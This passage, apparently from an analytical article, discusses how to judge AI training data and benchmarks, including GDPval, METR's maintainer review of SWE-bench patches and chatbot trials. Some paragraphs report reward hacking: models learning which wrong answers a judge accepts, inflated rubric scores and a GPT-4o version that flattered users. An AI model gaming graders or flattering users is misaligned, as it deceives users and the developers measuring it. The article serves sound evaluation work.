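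Scores on GDPval have since risen sharply. OpenAI reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Small gaps between these scores mean little, because the margin of error on each would be nearly 5 points if each of the 220 tasks counted once. OpenAI now also uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on that version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

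Because experts are expensive, other groups replace them with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval tasks to estimate the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, and uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare the work. Three model judges agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, slightly more than OpenAI's experts did. But models make some of the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they judge like experts. OpenAI's own automated grader matched its experts 66% of the time.

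GDPval tasks also supply all the background a person needs, which real jobs seldom do. Newer tests leave the agent to find the background, and scores are far lower. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model meets every criterion on only 3% of projects spread across thousands of messages and files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model succeeds at 12% of tasks on GDPx, a test the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. These tests may be closer to real work, but a pass rate near zero can't show which of two datasets is better. Every model scores zero on GDPx's legal tasks, so even a real improvement may not show.

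### Code that maintainers would accept

In software, the users of a model's output are often a project's maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them.

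To allow for inconsistent judgment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

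Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A vendor that sells coding tasks with automated tests should be concerned about both groups. If the agent is rewarded only for passing the tests, the reward does not encourage maintainable code.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise, so METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In the 27 tasks it checked, it found only one where the tests wrongly rejected a good change, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks as too strict. If the higher figure is right, the gap between the tests'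 judgments and the maintainers' is probably smaller than METR estimates.

### What happens to users

A maintainer's approval is still a prediction that the code will be useful. The code proves useful if it works for months without causing faults and if the programmer saved time. In an earlier METR study, published in 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified unaided. Those tools are now old, but the study is an example of high scores without a matching benefit.

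For the insurance chatbot, the developer could randomly give half the customers a version trained on the new comparisons and the other half the old version. It could then count how many people phone about the same problem within a week, how many report a claim too late, and how many claims depend on something the chatbot got wrong. If 20% of customers phone again and the new data reduces this to 18%, the trial needs about 6,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A large insurer might have that many in a few days, but late claims are rarer and take months to appear.

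Outcome measures also need to be chosen carefully. If a customer doesn't phone again, the chatbot may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up. Thumbs-up clicks are even less reliable, as OpenAI learned from a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

The insurer holds the claims and call records, and the chatbot's developer holds the conversations. The vendor usually learns only whether the customer accepted the batch. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements are part of the reason, but customers also have commercial reasons not to share results. They don't want rivals that use the same vendor to learn what works, and a vendor that knew its data had saved a customer millions would ask for a higher price. A customer that trained on data from several vendors at once may not know how much each vendor's data helped.

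### Better scores without better answers

Training comparisons avoid some of the problems of checking labels, but someone still has to choose a test and decide what scores well on it. If the test gives high scores for the same things as faulty guidelines, even a sound experiment will show a gain that doesn't help users.

The risk is greater when the test and the training data come from the same source. Surge wrote both the training tasks and the held-out tasks in its two experiments. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks in GDPx. If a developer buys data from one of them, its model could score higher by learning how that startup tends to write tasks, even if the data contains none of the test questions.

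Models can also learn to exploit the grader. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a model judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). That may be good enough for comparing two models that weren't trained against the judge, but training against a judge gives a model thousands of chances to learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta and colleagues warn that training exploits such noise efficiently. Their rubric writers try to reduce it by editing an answer until the correct verdict changes, then checking that the judge's verdict changes too. One judge had failed a poem for alliteration because it contained the words "his heart". The final test should still use a different judge, preferably a person.

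Developers can also raise a score without changing the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra carried the note "the maximum at any effort", and discusses the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get the best number. If chance moves each result by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average, as much as a useful dataset might add. Scoring rules matter too. When *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model credit for every fault it avoided in medical answers, its scores rose at every stage of training, because it seldom committed those faults anyway. A customer should therefore fix the test settings and scoring rule before either training run begins, and apply them to both models.

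### Cost, delay and what each method finds

The costs and delays in this table are rough estimates for an order like the insurance one.

| Method | Main cost | Delay | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training comparison | Repeated training runs | Days to weeks | Data that teaches nothing or does harm | A test that rewards the wrong thing |
| Score before training | Computing time | Hours to days | Repetition, narrow coverage, unsuitable difficulty | Guidelines that favour the wrong answer |
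| Expert comparison | Hundreds of hours of expert time | Weeks | Work that a professional would reject | Needs that only the user knows |
| Outcomes in use | A live trial with thousands of people | Days to months | Answers that fail the people who rely on them | Which dataset caused the failure |

The developer can remove the weakness in the last row by combining methods. It trains two versions of the chatbot that differ only in the new comparisons, then gives each to a random half of its customers. This is the most convincing of the four tests, but it exposes real people to a chatbot that may be worse. Experts should therefore look for dangerous answers first, even if they cannot tell which version customers will find more useful.

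The developer can also use outcomes to improve the next order. If customers with burst pipes reported their claims sooner after reading short answers than after long ones, it could rewrite the guidelines and send the vendor gold items with correct answers based on that evidence. It would have to pool hundreds of similar conversations, because one customer's late claim could have many causes. The vendor would then test annotators against what had helped customers, without seeing any claims records.
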